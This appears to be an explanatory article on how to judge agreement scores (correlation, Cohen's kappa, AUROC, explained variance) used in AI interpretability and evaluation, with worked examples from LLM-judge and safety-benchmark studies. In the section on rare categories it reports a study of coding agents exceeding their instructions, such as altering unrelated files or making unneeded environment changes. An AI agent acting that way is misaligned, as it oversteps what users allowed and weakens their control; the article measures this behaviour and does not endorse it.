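# How much agreement is enough: thresholds for interpretability and evaluation claims about AI models

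## Agreement scores and the claims that rest on them

Researchers who study AI models often support a claim by showing that two sets of measurements match. For example, they compare a language model's grades with people's grades, a written explanation of part of a network with what that part does, or one safety test with another. An agreement score is a number that measures how close the match is, and researchers usually describe it with a word such as "strong" or "weak". Agreement scores are common in both interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, and evaluation, which measures how a model behaves.

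An agreement score alone cannot justify the word used to describe it. A score of 0.60 is barely better than guessing on one common scale and much better than guessing on another, and even on a single scale its meaning depends on what it is compared with. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, argue that calling an effect "small" or "large" is meaningless without saying what it is being compared to or for what purpose. Interpretability has the same problem. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, propose a framework for testing interpretability claims but concede that its thresholds, the values a score must reach before researchers call a claim supported, may lack theoretical grounding.

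### Three claims that rest on agreement

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent. One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) trains SAEs that use 64 features at a time, and the dictionary has four features for every entry in the activation. Another language model can then read passages on which a feature is active and describe what the feature responds to. The claim is that this description predicts where the feature will be active.

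OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published in 2023, put a number on that claim for single neurons. GPT-4 wrote and scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, and just over 1,000 of them reached 0.8. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out a version of the procedure for SAE features:

1. Researchers record the feature's activation on every token (a word or piece of a word) of 50,000 text fragments, each 64 tokens long, and rescale the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
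2. They give GPT-4 five of the twenty fragments with the highest activations and ask for an explanation.
3. GPT-3.5 uses the explanation to guess the activation on each token of ten other fragments, five highly active and five random.
4. The correlation between the guesses and the real activations is the feature's automatic interpretability score.

Other work uses much the same name for different numbers. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) describe a variant called detection, in which the scoring model only predicts whether each passage activates the feature. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports the share of such predictions that are correct. Probes raise a similar issue. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that learns to predict a property, such as sentence length, from a model's activations, and its score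 measures how well those predictions match the known answers.

LLM judges are language models that grade the outputs of other models. Because human grading is slow and expensive, researchers check a judge against people on a sample and then let it grade the rest. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, a tool that generates tests for unwanted behaviour, labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared 11 judge models with those labels. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, and they describe Bloom's evaluations as correlating "strongly" with their own judgments. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers, each graded by three people. They required a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80, which 36 judges reached, and 27 of those also passed a second test based on Cohen's kappa.

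The remaining claim is that two metrics rank models similarly, so a developer who has one score doesn't need the other. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collected scores for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, mostly ranked the models in a similar order. Benchmarks for refusal, for bias and for detecting unsafe content often ranked them differently, and many pairs had correlations that were near zero or negative.

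### What each score measures

Six scores carry most of these claims. They do not share a zero point, which is the commonest way to misread them.

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 1 | Typical value for unrelated measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | no linear relation | all points on one rising straight line | 0 |
| Spearman's ρ | no overall tendency for high ranks to go together | identical order | 0 |
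| Kendall's τ | as many pairs in opposite order as in the same order | every pair in the same order | 0 |
| Cohen's κ | agreement at the level of chance | identical ratings | 0 |
| AUROC | every negative item above every positive one | every positive item above every negative one | 0.5 |
| Explained variance | no better than always guessing the average | exact reconstruction | 0 or below |

Pearson's r takes each item's distance from the average on one measure, multiplies it by the item's distance from the average on the other, adds up the products and rescales the sum so that it falls between −1 and 1:

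r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Correlation depends only on how far each grade is from its average, so a constant offset has no effect on it. Han and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary judge that marks every answer 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 with the human grades but a kappa of 0.45. For the same reason, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports the average absolute gap between judge and human grades alongside the correlations.

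Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks, so it reaches 1 whenever two metrics order the models identically, however uneven the gaps between scores. Kendall's τ is the number of model pairs that the two metrics order the same way minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. The three coefficients are not interchangeable. In data with a bivariate normal distribution, a Pearson correlation of 0.60 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.58 but a Kendall correlation of only about 0.41. A Kendall correlation of 0.41 means that the two metrics disagree about which model is safer in roughly three out of ten pairs.

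A single rank correlation also doesn't show where in the ranking the disagreement is. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models under several harm benchmarks and scoring methods. The safest and least safe models stayed in roughly the same positions, while one model in the middle moved across nine positions. The middle of the ranking is usually where a buyer needs help.

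Kendall's W measures agreement among more than two rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance level is above 0, and for four unrelated rankings W averages 0.25. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports W = 0.10 for four benchmarks and 12 models, which is no more agreement than random orderings would produce.

Cohen's kappa applies when two raters sort items into categories, such as pass and fail. It subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

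κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is calculated from how often each rater uses each category. If two raters each flag 10% of transcripts as deceptive, they would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. If each had flagged half the transcripts, the same observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. The correction for chance matters a good deal in safety work, where the behaviour of interest is often rare, but it is sizeable in ordinary cases too. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a judge with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59. Those figures imply an expected agreement of about 51%, roughly what two raters would reach by chance if each put half the items in each of two categories.

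AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits probes and other methods that give each item a numerical score when the true answer is yes or no. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so an AUROC of 0.60 is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Van der Ben and colleagues scored the same kind of feature descriptions on Pythia-160M, a small language model, using both simulation, which is measured by Pearson's r, and detection, which is measured by AUROC. Average scores across four text collections ran from 0.57 to 0.71 for simulation and from 0.66 to 0.69 for detection. These ranges are not directly comparable because the chance level for Pearson's r is 0, not 0.5.

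Explained variance measures how well a reconstruction matches the original activations. It is one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. SAE researchers use it routinely, and *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to text descriptions of activations. One model describes an activation, another reconstructs the activation from the description, and the score measures how much of the original variation the reconstructions recover.

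Even a nearly perfect value can be misleading. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance. But about 99.9% of the variance in that model lies along a single direction, which the SAEs reproduced almost exactly. They missed 33% of the variance outside that direction, where most of the content is.

When the prediction is a best-fitting straight line, explained variance equals r squared, so a correlation of 0.60 and an explained variance of 0.36 describe the same fit. Funder and Ozer object to squaring correlations to judge the size of an effect. In their example, a player wins 5 cents if a nickel lands heads and 10 cents if a dime does. The payoff correlates at 0.45 with the nickel and 0.89 with the dime, a two-to-one ratio that matches the coins' values. Squaring the correlations gives 0.20 and 0.80, which makes the dime seem to matter four times as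 much as the nickel.

### Whether agreement exists, how large it is, and whether it is enough

Suppose a team scores 20 models on two safety metrics and finds a Pearson correlation of r = 0.60 between them. The team also repeats both measurements and finds reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70. Reliability is how closely a metric's repeated scores agree, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A test of statistical significance assesses whether there is any agreement at all. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this far from zero if the true correlation were zero, and here it is about 0.005. With 20 models, any correlation beyond about 0.44 in either direction is significant at the customary 0.05 level. With fewer models, the correlation must be stronger to reach significance. *RSI Arena* (2026), which compares benchmark rankings with human ratings of ten models, notes that a Spearman correlation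 below 0.65 could arise by chance.

A small p-value does not imply a close match. A correlation of 0.10 across 1,000 items has a p-value of about 0.0015, which is lower than the p-value for the two safety metrics, even though the correlation is far weaker. The American Statistical Association's 2016 statement, *The ASA Statement on p values Context Process and Purpose*, includes the principle that a p-value does not measure the size of an effect or its importance.

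The magnitude of a relation or difference is its effect size, and for the two safety metrics the best estimate is 0.60. How precise that estimate is can be worked out with Fisher's transformation, which converts r into a quantity z whose sampling error is close to normal:

- z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] = ½ ln 4 = 0.693
- standard error = 1/√(n − 3) = 1/√17 = 0.243
- 95% interval for z = 0.693 ± 1.96 × 0.243, or 0.218 to 1.169
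- the same interval converted back to r = 0.21 to 0.82

So the data are about as consistent with a true correlation of 0.25, at which the metrics have little in common, as with one of 0.80, at which they rank most models similarly. Twenty models are enough to exclude a correlation of zero, but too few to show whether the correlation is weak or strong. With 200 models, the same observed correlation of 0.60 would have an interval of 0.50 to 0.68.

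The formula also assumes that the models are independent, which they seldom are, because several usually come from the same developer. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared scores on a benchmark of harmful agent tasks with scores on a separate jailbreak test for 19 models. After adjusting for general knowledge, they found a Spearman correlation of 0.72. Fisher's formula would give an interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9, but they resampled whole developers instead of single models and got 0.17 to 0.97.

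An earlier result from the same researchers disappeared when they included more models. Across seven models, two of their safety benchmarks correlated at −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from those 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Even if the team knew the correlation was exactly 0.60, it would still have to decide whether that is enough to claim that one metric can replace the other. The p-value and the interval don't help with that decision, which can depend on what the score is compared with. *DeepSurvey* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.65 between an LLM judge and human experts. A random rater scored about zero against the same experts, and the experts agreed with one another at 0.70, so the judge looks nearly as good as a person.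 But 0.65 looks mediocre next to the median kappa of 0.78 in the ten studies that the healthcare review collected.

Researchers take five positions on what to compare an agreement score with. Some use a fixed scale, such as Cohen's, on which a correlation of 0.50 or more is "large". Some compare the score with the results usual in their field. Others run the same analysis where they know the claimed relation is absent, for instance on a network with random weights or on data with shuffled pairings, and measure how far the real score exceeds this null baseline. Measurement specialists often compare the score with the highest agreement one can expect given the noise in both measurements. The last group sets the threshold according to the consequences of a mistake in the decision that depends on the score.

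## The case for fixed labels such as "moderate" and "strong"

A fixed scale gives each range of scores a label that doesn't depend on what the researcher measured. Two scales are widely used. For correlations, most researchers follow the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who called 0.10 small, 0.30 medium and 0.50 large. For Cohen's kappa, they usually follow the bands that the biostatisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977.

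### Where the labels came from

Cohen wanted psychologists to run larger studies. In *A Power Primer* (1992), he recalls reviewing the 1960 volume of a psychology journal and finding that its studies had, on average, a 48% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. This chance, called statistical power, depends on the number of observations, the strictness of the significance test and the true size of the effect. To work out how many observations to collect, researchers therefore have to choose an effect size before seeing any data. Cohen thought they found this step the hardest, and his labels gave them a number to start from. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 0.05 level, a study needs 783 observations if the true correlation is 0.10, 85 if it is 0.30 and 28 if it is 0.50.

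Cohen first defined a medium effect as one that a careful observer would probably notice with the naked eye. A small effect was noticeably smaller but not trivial, and a large effect was as far above medium as small was below it. He chose the matching correlations from his reading of psychology. For example, tests of creativity correlated with one another at about 0.30, and IQ correlated with school grades at about 0.50, which was near the top of what psychologists found when they compared two different traits.

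Cohen acknowledged that these values had little support. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, quote him calling them "necessarily somewhat arbitrary" in 1962 and later admitting that he had based them on his own intuition. They add that he never reviewed published effects systematically. He told readers to use the values only when they had no better basis for an estimate, and to set their own if his didn't suit their field. By 1992 he could point to surveys in which the medium value was close to the average effect in various fields, but he learned this only after choosing the values.

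The kappa bands have an even narrower origin. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, mainly present statistical tests for comparing observers. Their example is a pair of neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, who sorted the same patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. To keep their wording consistent, they gave each range of kappa a name:

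| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| below 0 | poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | almost perfect |

Landis and Koch call the divisions "clearly arbitrary", give no reason for where they put the boundaries, and offer them as benchmarks for discussing one example. In that example, the neurologists agreed on 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of the 69 New Orleans patients, giving kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30, both "fair". The bands are now used well beyond that example. A handbook chapter from AgreeStat, which specialises in agreement between raters, counts them among the most widely used benchmarks.

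### What conventions are good for

An arbitrary convention can still be useful. Cohen defended his own conventions by arguing that all conventions are arbitrary and need only not be unreasonable. The 0.05 significance level is arbitrary too, but readers benefit from knowing what "significant" means without checking each time.

Words such as "moderate" help because people are poor at reading correlations unaided. In an experiment that Oakes published in 1982, 30 academic psychologists tried to make up 12 pairs of ranks with a correlation of 0.50. The median correlation of their attempts was 0.76. Another 30 looked at 12 pairs that did correlate at 0.50, and their median estimate was 0.26. If academic psychologists misjudge correlations this badly, a reader from another field will get little from a bare coefficient. A label at least places the number on a scale that other people use. Cohen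 also tried to make his labels match across different statistics, so that a medium difference between two group averages is about as large as a medium correlation.

AI researchers use the kappa bands this way. *LAMUS* (Wang, Pobbathi and Chen, 2026) presents a collection of 2.9 million sentences from US Supreme Court opinions, each of which a language model labelled as a fact, an issue, a rule, analysis, a conclusion or something else. To check the categories, two experts independently labelled 600 of the sentences. They agreed on 87.3% of them, giving a kappa of 0.85, which the paper describes as "almost perfect agreement according to standard interpretation scales", a description that a lawyer who has never heard of kappa can understand.

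A convention also gives researchers a threshold they didn't set themselves. Researchers who set a threshold after seeing a score can always pick one that the score passes. A scale from 1977 predates today's language models, so it can't have been designed to favor one of them.

Fixed labels are most persuasive when researchers pick the convention least favorable to their own conclusion. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested whether three LLM judges agreed about the answers of medical chatbots. The judges decided whether each answer told the patient to manage symptoms at home, to visit a medical service, or to seek a laboratory test or a specialist. The researchers took a kappa of 0.60 as the minimum for strong agreement, and noted that many texts set the minimum at 0.80. The average kappa was 0.118, and no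 pair of judges reached 0.50. Because agreement fell below even the lower minimum, the finding doesn't depend on a strict threshold.

The third use, and the one Cohen had in mind, is planning a study when there are no earlier results to go by. This happens often in AI research, where a metric may be only a few weeks old when a team has to decide how many models to test it on. Suppose a team plans to compare two new safety metrics on 20 models. If the true correlation is large by Cohen's definition, the team has a little over a 60% chance of finding a significant result. If it is medium (0.30), the chance is about one in four. The team therefore knows before running the study that 20 models would probably be too few to detect anything but a large correlation. The value of 0.30 is arbitrary, but that matters little here because the team can repeat the calculation for 0.25 or 0.40 and see how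 the answer changes.

Teams also use fixed labels to describe finished results, and most of the problems start with this use. By then the team has an estimate and an interval, so the label adds only a comparison with whatever standard its author had in mind.

### Rival tables

The argument from a shared vocabulary assumes that researchers share one. easystats' *Automated Interpretation of Indices of Effect Size*, the guide to a statistics package that attaches labels to scores automatically, lists five different scales for correlations. They include Cohen's, one from James Evans's 1996 statistics textbook and one that Lovakov and Agadullina based on published effects in social psychology in 2021. Here is how those three label the same correlations:

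| Correlation | Cohen | Evans | Lovakov and Agadullina |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | small | very weak | small |
| 0.25 | small | weak | moderate |
| 0.35 | moderate | weak | moderate |
| 0.45 | moderate | moderate | large |
| 0.55 | large | moderate | large |

A correlation of 0.35 is "weak" on Evans's scale, "moderate" on Cohen's, and "large" on both Gignac and Szodorai's and Funder and Ozer's. A referee would accept any of these published scales, so an author can look at the score first and choose the scale second. This removes much of the protection that an outside threshold was supposed to give. Naming the scale before collecting data would restore it. An author who hasn't done that can at least cite the scale along with the label, so that readers can look up what "moderate" meant.

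Even Cohen's scale for correlations, the best known, gets misquoted. The introduction to the same easystats guide gives its values as 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60, while the guide's table correctly lists 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50.

The label for a kappa value also depends on the scale. The healthcare review's median of 0.78 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, "good" on one from Douglas Altman's 1991 textbook and "excellent" on one from the statistician Joseph Fleiss. Liu and colleagues used 0.60 as the threshold for "strong" agreement, but Landis and Koch's scale puts it at the top of "moderate".

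Merging categories can also change the label when nobody's judgment has changed. If the Winnipeg patients' four classes are merged into two, with certain and probable cases in one and the rest in the other, the neurologists' raw agreement rises from 43% to 74% and their kappa from 0.21 to 0.41, which moves them from "fair" to "moderate". Researchers do the same when they reduce a judge's five-point grades to pass or fail, which may be sensible if only passing matters. But the two kappas describe different tasks, and a reader who sees only the label won't know which task it refers to.

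People also apply the labels to statistics for which they make little sense. The easystats guide applies the 1977 bands to Kendall's W. Four unrelated rankings have an average W of 0.25, which falls in the band for "fair agreement".

### Two measures of the same thing

Cohen meant his labels for correlations between different things, such as IQ and school grades. He deliberately excluded reliability coefficients, which he said are generally much higher than 0.50, his value for a "large" correlation.

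Many agreement claims about AI models are claims that two metrics measure the same property. A team makes this claim when it wants to replace one safety metric with another. IQ predicts school grades about as well as anything in Cohen's examples, but not well enough for a school to grade pupils by IQ instead of exams.

Psychologists call agreement between two measures of one property convergent validity, and they set higher thresholds for it than Cohen's. Carlson and Herdman (2012), in *Understanding the Impact of Convergent Validity on Research Results*, recommend correlations above 0.70 and advise against using a substitute measure when the correlation is below 0.50, which is where Cohen's "large" effects begin. Han and colleagues set an even stricter threshold of 0.80 for LLM judges.

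Some arithmetic shows why a substitute needs such a high correlation. Suppose metric A correlates with the rate of real incidents after a model's release, and a developer wants to use metric B in its place. If r(AB) is the correlation between the metrics and r(AC) is the correlation of A with incidents, then the correlation of B with incidents must lie within these limits:

r(AB) · r(AC) ± √[(1 − r(AB)²) · (1 − r(AC)²)]

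Let A correlate with incidents at 0.50. The possible values for B are then:

| Correlation between A and B | Lowest possible for B and incidents | Highest possible for B and incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.39 | 0.99 |
| 0.70 | −0.27 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.83 |

If the metrics correlate at 0.60, B's correlation with incidents could be anywhere from negative to almost perfect. The extremes are unlikely. If B is related to incidents only through what it shares with A, its correlation with them is 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30. But in this example, B is certain to correlate positively with incidents, as A does, only if the metrics correlate above about 0.87. The recommended 0.70 is therefore a compromise, and a developer choosing which models to release might reasonably want a higher threshold.

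Cutoffs for convergent validity are still fixed labels, and like other fixed labels they don't mark a sharp natural boundary. They are the better choice here because they were set with substitute measures in mind.

### Rare categories

No choice of table can solve a further difficulty, which is that kappa falls when one category is rare, even if raw agreement stays the same. Suppose two raters mark 100 transcripts as deceptive or not and disagree about four of them:

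| | Balanced categories | Rare deception |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say deceptive | 48 | 1 |
| Both say not deceptive | 48 | 95 |
| Only the first says deceptive | 2 | 2 |
| Only the second says deceptive | 2 | 2 |
| Raw agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 94.2% |
| Kappa | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Label on the 1977 bands | almost perfect | fair |

The raters gain 46 of the 50 percentage points of agreement available above chance in the balanced case, and 1.8 of the 5.8 available in the rare case.

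Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox. The low kappa is partly justified, although some treat it as a flaw in the statistic. When one rater calls a transcript deceptive, the other agrees 48 times out of 50 in the balanced case, but only once out of three in the rare case. Anyone who wants to find deceptive transcripts should be much less happy with the second pair of raters, and kappa reflects this difference while raw agreement does not. The label "fair" is harder to defend, since it could equally describe raters who disagree on a third of a balanced set.

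The AI literature has cases of this. Liu and colleagues asked their judges three questions, including whether an answer recommended a laboratory test or a specialist, which few answers did. On that question, the judges Llama and Qwen agreed on 96.22% of answers and had a kappa of 0.000. Olmo and Qwen agreed on 96.24% and had a kappa of 0.375.

The published figures indicate that Llama almost certainly never found a recommendation of this kind. If one rater gives every item the same label, observed and expected agreement are identical and kappa is zero. If Llama never answered yes, the other judges answered yes whenever they disagreed with it, which was on 2.4% of answers for Olmo and 3.8% for Qwen. Those two rates, with 96.24% agreement between Olmo and Qwen, give a kappa of exactly 0.375. Llama's agreement of 96% or more with the other judges therefore shows only that such recommendations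 are rare.

In a study of coding agents, the same effect pushed kappa below zero. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents go beyond their instructions, for example by changing files unrelated to the task. Three people labelled 200 runs, and the researchers compared the majority view with the verdicts of LLM judges. One question was whether an agent had made unnecessary changes to its computing environment, such as installing packages. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the judges, agreed with the majority in 98% of runs, but its kappa was −0.01, which is "poor".

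An agreement of 98% means four disagreements in 200 runs. Kappa would be −0.01 if, for example, the people flagged two runs and the judge flagged two different ones. If both had also flagged one more run, with the same four disagreements, that single run would have raised kappa to about 0.32 and changed the label to "fair".

Do and colleagues attribute the negative values largely to the rarity of violations, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. In their main text, they rely on the percentages and describe the judges' agreement with people on this question as strong, which is too generous. If the people flagged two runs, a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with them 99% of the time, more often than Claude did. The sample contains too few violations to show whether any of the judges can recognise one.

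The study's main judge, Gemini-3-Flash, also had a kappa of −0.01 on the same question. The researchers used it to report that one agent made unnecessary changes to its environment in 53% of runs on one type of task, but the validation offers almost no evidence about how many of those runs were judged correctly. The evidence is much better for a different question, whether the agent had read the right files, on which the same judge agreed with people in 96.5% of runs and had a kappa of 0.85.

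Researchers can avoid the problem by sampling more of the rare category. The Supreme Court study did this by drawing 100 sentences from each of its six categories, which keeps chance agreement to about 17%. But the resulting kappa applies only to the balanced sample. In the Texas criminal opinions that the same project used to test its models, 62% of the sentences are facts. If two annotators used the six categories in the Texas proportions and still agreed on 87.3% of sentences, their kappa would be about 0.78, and the label would drop from "almost perfect" to "substantial". Reporting the full table of counts next to kappa, as in the deception example, lets readers see whether the sample was balanced.

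### The labels for a correlation of 0.60

The correlation of 0.60 between the two safety metrics, scored on 20 models, rates well on the general scales. It is "large" on Cohen's scale and on Lovakov and Agadullina's, and just reaches "strong" on Evans's, where 0.59 would be "moderate". For two measures of the same property, Carlson and Herdman treat 0.50 as the minimum and recommend 0.70, so 0.60 meets their minimum but falls short of their recommendation.

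The team could also turn the scores into categories by using each metric to split the models into a safer half and a less safe half. If the scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.60, the metrics would put about 70% of models in the same half. This gives a kappa of about 0.41, which is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale. With only 20 models, the nearest possible result is 14 matches, which gives a kappa of 0.40 and the label "fair".

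None of these labels reflects the uncertainty in the estimate of 0.60. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.21 to 0.82, which is from "weak" to "very strong" on Evans's scale.

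## Comparing a score with the results a field usually gets

A correlation of 0.60 is "large" on Cohen's scale whether it comes from a study of personality or of AI models. Some researchers prefer to call a result large only if it is large compared with earlier results of the same kind. Schäfer and Schwarz point out that Cohen himself preferred this method to his own fixed values.

Funder and Ozer compare the method to judging height. People can tell that someone is tall because they have met many other people, and a researcher who knows a range of results can judge a new correlation the same way. Funder and Ozer suggest starting with familiar relationships. Taking an antihistamine correlates with relief from sneezing and a runny nose at 0.11, being male correlates with weight at 0.26, and height correlates with weight at 0.44 among American adults.

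### What psychologists usually find

Gignac and Szodorai (2016), in *Effect size guidelines for individual differences researchers*, collected 708 correlations from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. A quarter of the correlations were below 0.11, half were below 0.19 and three quarters were below 0.29. Fewer than 3% reached 0.50, Cohen's threshold for a large correlation. Gignac and Szodorai therefore suggest treating 0.10 as relatively small, 0.20 as typical and 0.30 as relatively large.

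Other surveys give similar figures. Funder and Ozer cite a 2003 survey by Richard and colleagues, in which the average published effect in social psychology was 0.21, and a smaller survey of personality research with the same average. In *Correlational effect size benchmarks* (2015), Bosco and colleagues divided 147,328 correlations from two applied psychology journals into three equal groups by size. The cutoffs between the groups were roughly a third to a half of Cohen's values.

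Funder and Ozer propose their own scale, "somewhat tongue-in-cheek", for reliably estimated effects: 0.05 is very small, 0.10 small, 0.20 medium, 0.30 large, and 0.40 or more very large. The scale reflects both typical results and how small effects can add up when they repeat many times.

They expect most psychological effects at the top of the scale, 0.40 or more, to be gross overestimates. One famous pair of experiments, with 30 people each, found that people walked more slowly after unscrambling words associated with old age. The effects were equivalent to correlations of 0.48 and 0.38, about as strong as the relation between height and weight. Later attempts to repeat the finding mostly failed. Both effects are medium on Cohen's scale, which sounds unremarkable, but anyone who had compared them with the relation between height and weight might have become suspicious much sooner.

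### What the published record leaves out

The method only works if published results are a fair sample of what researchers find. Schäfer and Schwarz checked this by drawing 900 articles at random from journals in nine branches of psychology and recording the first effect that bore on each article's main question. They also collected all the preregistered studies they could find, 93 in total. Researchers who preregister a study make their methods and planned analysis public before collecting data, so they can't easily try several analyses and report the most impressive one. Schäfer and Schwarz could convert 684 of the ordinary effects and 89 of the preregistered effects to correlations:

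| | Not preregistered | Preregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the lowest third | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Median of all effects | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Median of the highest third | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Share statistically significant | 79% | 64% |

A correlation of 0.25 is smaller than usual by the first column and larger than usual by the second.

The likely causes are publication bias and researchers choosing analyses after seeing the data. Journals favour significant results, and in a small study only a large correlation is significant. Suppose many teams each compare two metrics on 20 models, the true correlation is always 0.30, and only the teams with significant results publish. Every published correlation would be at least 0.44, and the average would be about 0.55. Someone surveying that literature would conclude that 0.55 is typical and dismiss an accurate estimate of 0.30 as disappointing.

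The two groups of studies also differed in other ways. More than half of the preregistered studies were replications, and researchers may be more likely to repeat findings they doubt. Also, 71% of the preregistered studies and 43% of the others compared separate groups of people, a design that tends to give smaller effects. But the difference in design can't explain the gap, because it persists among studies that compared separate groups, where the median was 0.34 without preregistration and 0.12 with it. Schäfer and Schwarz add that some researchers may preregister because they expect a small effect. However, only 16 of the preregistered studies were registered reports, which a journal accepts before the results exist, so some publication bias may remain in the preregistered group.

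A large replication project that they cite suggests similar inflation. When it repeated 100 published studies, the average effect fell from 0.40 to 0.20. The inflation isn't uniform, so halving every published effect would be a poor correction. Among studies that took all their measurements from the same people, the median effect was 0.38 without preregistration and 0.31 with it, although only 26 of these studies were preregistered.

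Funder and Ozer also expect the published average of 0.21 to be too high, so they conclude that a new study that finds 0.21 has probably found a larger effect than is typical. This applies only if the new estimate is free of the same bias.

The choice of field also matters. In Schäfer and Schwarz's sample, effects were largest in areas such as experimental and biological psychology and much smaller in social and developmental psychology. The confidence intervals for the medians of biological and social psychology didn't overlap. Schäfer and Schwarz suggest that more reliable instruments are one reason for the larger effects. A result can be ordinary in one branch of psychology and impressive in another, so "large for psychology" means little. Comparing within a subfield is fairer but leaves fewer results to compare with.

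### Common results and important results

Even an unbiased survey would show only how common a result is. Panzarella, Beribisky and Cribbie (2021), in *Denouncing the use of field-specific effect size distributions to inform magnitude*, criticise researchers for treating a result as important because it is large for the field. In one of their examples, taking aspirin correlated at only 0.02 with a lower risk of dying from a heart attack, yet it saved many lives. In another, a reading programme for schools in poor areas had a very large effect by the usual guidelines, but pupils' academic performance didn't meaningfully improve.

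*Benchmarking a Misnomer* (Simpson, 2021) points out that if meteorologists divided a set of wind speeds into thirds and called the top third gales, they could end up calling a light breeze a gale. Similarly, if most pairs of safety metrics correlated below 0.30, a pair at 0.35 would rank near the top, but a developer would still be unwise to replace one metric with the other.

Panzarella and colleagues looked at peer-reviewed articles citing three sets of field benchmarks, including Gignac and Szodorai's, and found that 62.5% of the articles used the published cutoffs to interpret their own effects.

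Defenders of field benchmarks can reply that they never claimed the benchmarks measure importance. Gignac and Szodorai offer their values for use "in the absence of any other information" and for interpreting results "from a normative perspective", meaning by comparison with what is usual. *Interpreting the magnitude of predictor effect sizes*, which concerns ways of selecting job applicants, keeps the words "small", "medium" and "large" but warns employers not to rule out a predictor because its effect is small or medium. Panzarella and colleagues accept that it is very important to know how large effects in a discipline tend to be.

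The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the word "large", which many readers take to mean "important". Researchers can avoid the confusion by writing "larger than three quarters of the correlations in this field" instead. Whether the result is large enough for a particular use is a separate question.

### Typical agreement for LLM judges

The closest thing AI research has to these surveys is probably the healthcare review of LLM judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* covers 134 studies and summarises how closely judges matched human experts on three kinds of score:

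| Score | Number of studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation (Pearson or Spearman) | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

A team whose medical judge reaches a kappa of 0.65 can see from this table that most published judges did better. This comparison is more informative than Landis and Koch's label for the same score, "substantial".

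But the medians cover very different tasks. A judge that checked statements in summaries of hospital stays agreed with experts on 89% of 13,290 statements, while one that assessed mental-health counselling agreed with them on 73%. A team working on counselling should compare its judge with other counselling judges, but the review includes very few of them, since it has at most 13 studies for each score.

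The choice of human reference makes an even bigger difference. In one study, a judge scored 0.83 when it only had to agree with at least one expert, and 0.51 when it had to agree with the majority. That 0.32 drop is slightly larger than the range across the 13 studies. Two judges' agreement scores are therefore hard to compare unless both studies combined their experts' opinions the same way.

There are reasons to suspect publication bias, which the review doesn't discuss. The judge is usually a tool for measuring something else, so researchers who find poor agreement can rewrite the prompt or switch to another model and report only the version that worked. They can also try several judges and keep the best, as the Bloom team openly did with 11. The judge that scores best has usually had some luck, so its score on new transcripts would probably be a little lower.

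Some evidence points the other way. 46 of the 134 studies were preprints, which researchers can post without persuading a journal that the results are interesting. Poor results also get published, such as the low kappas that Liu and colleagues reported, although their paper was about disagreement.

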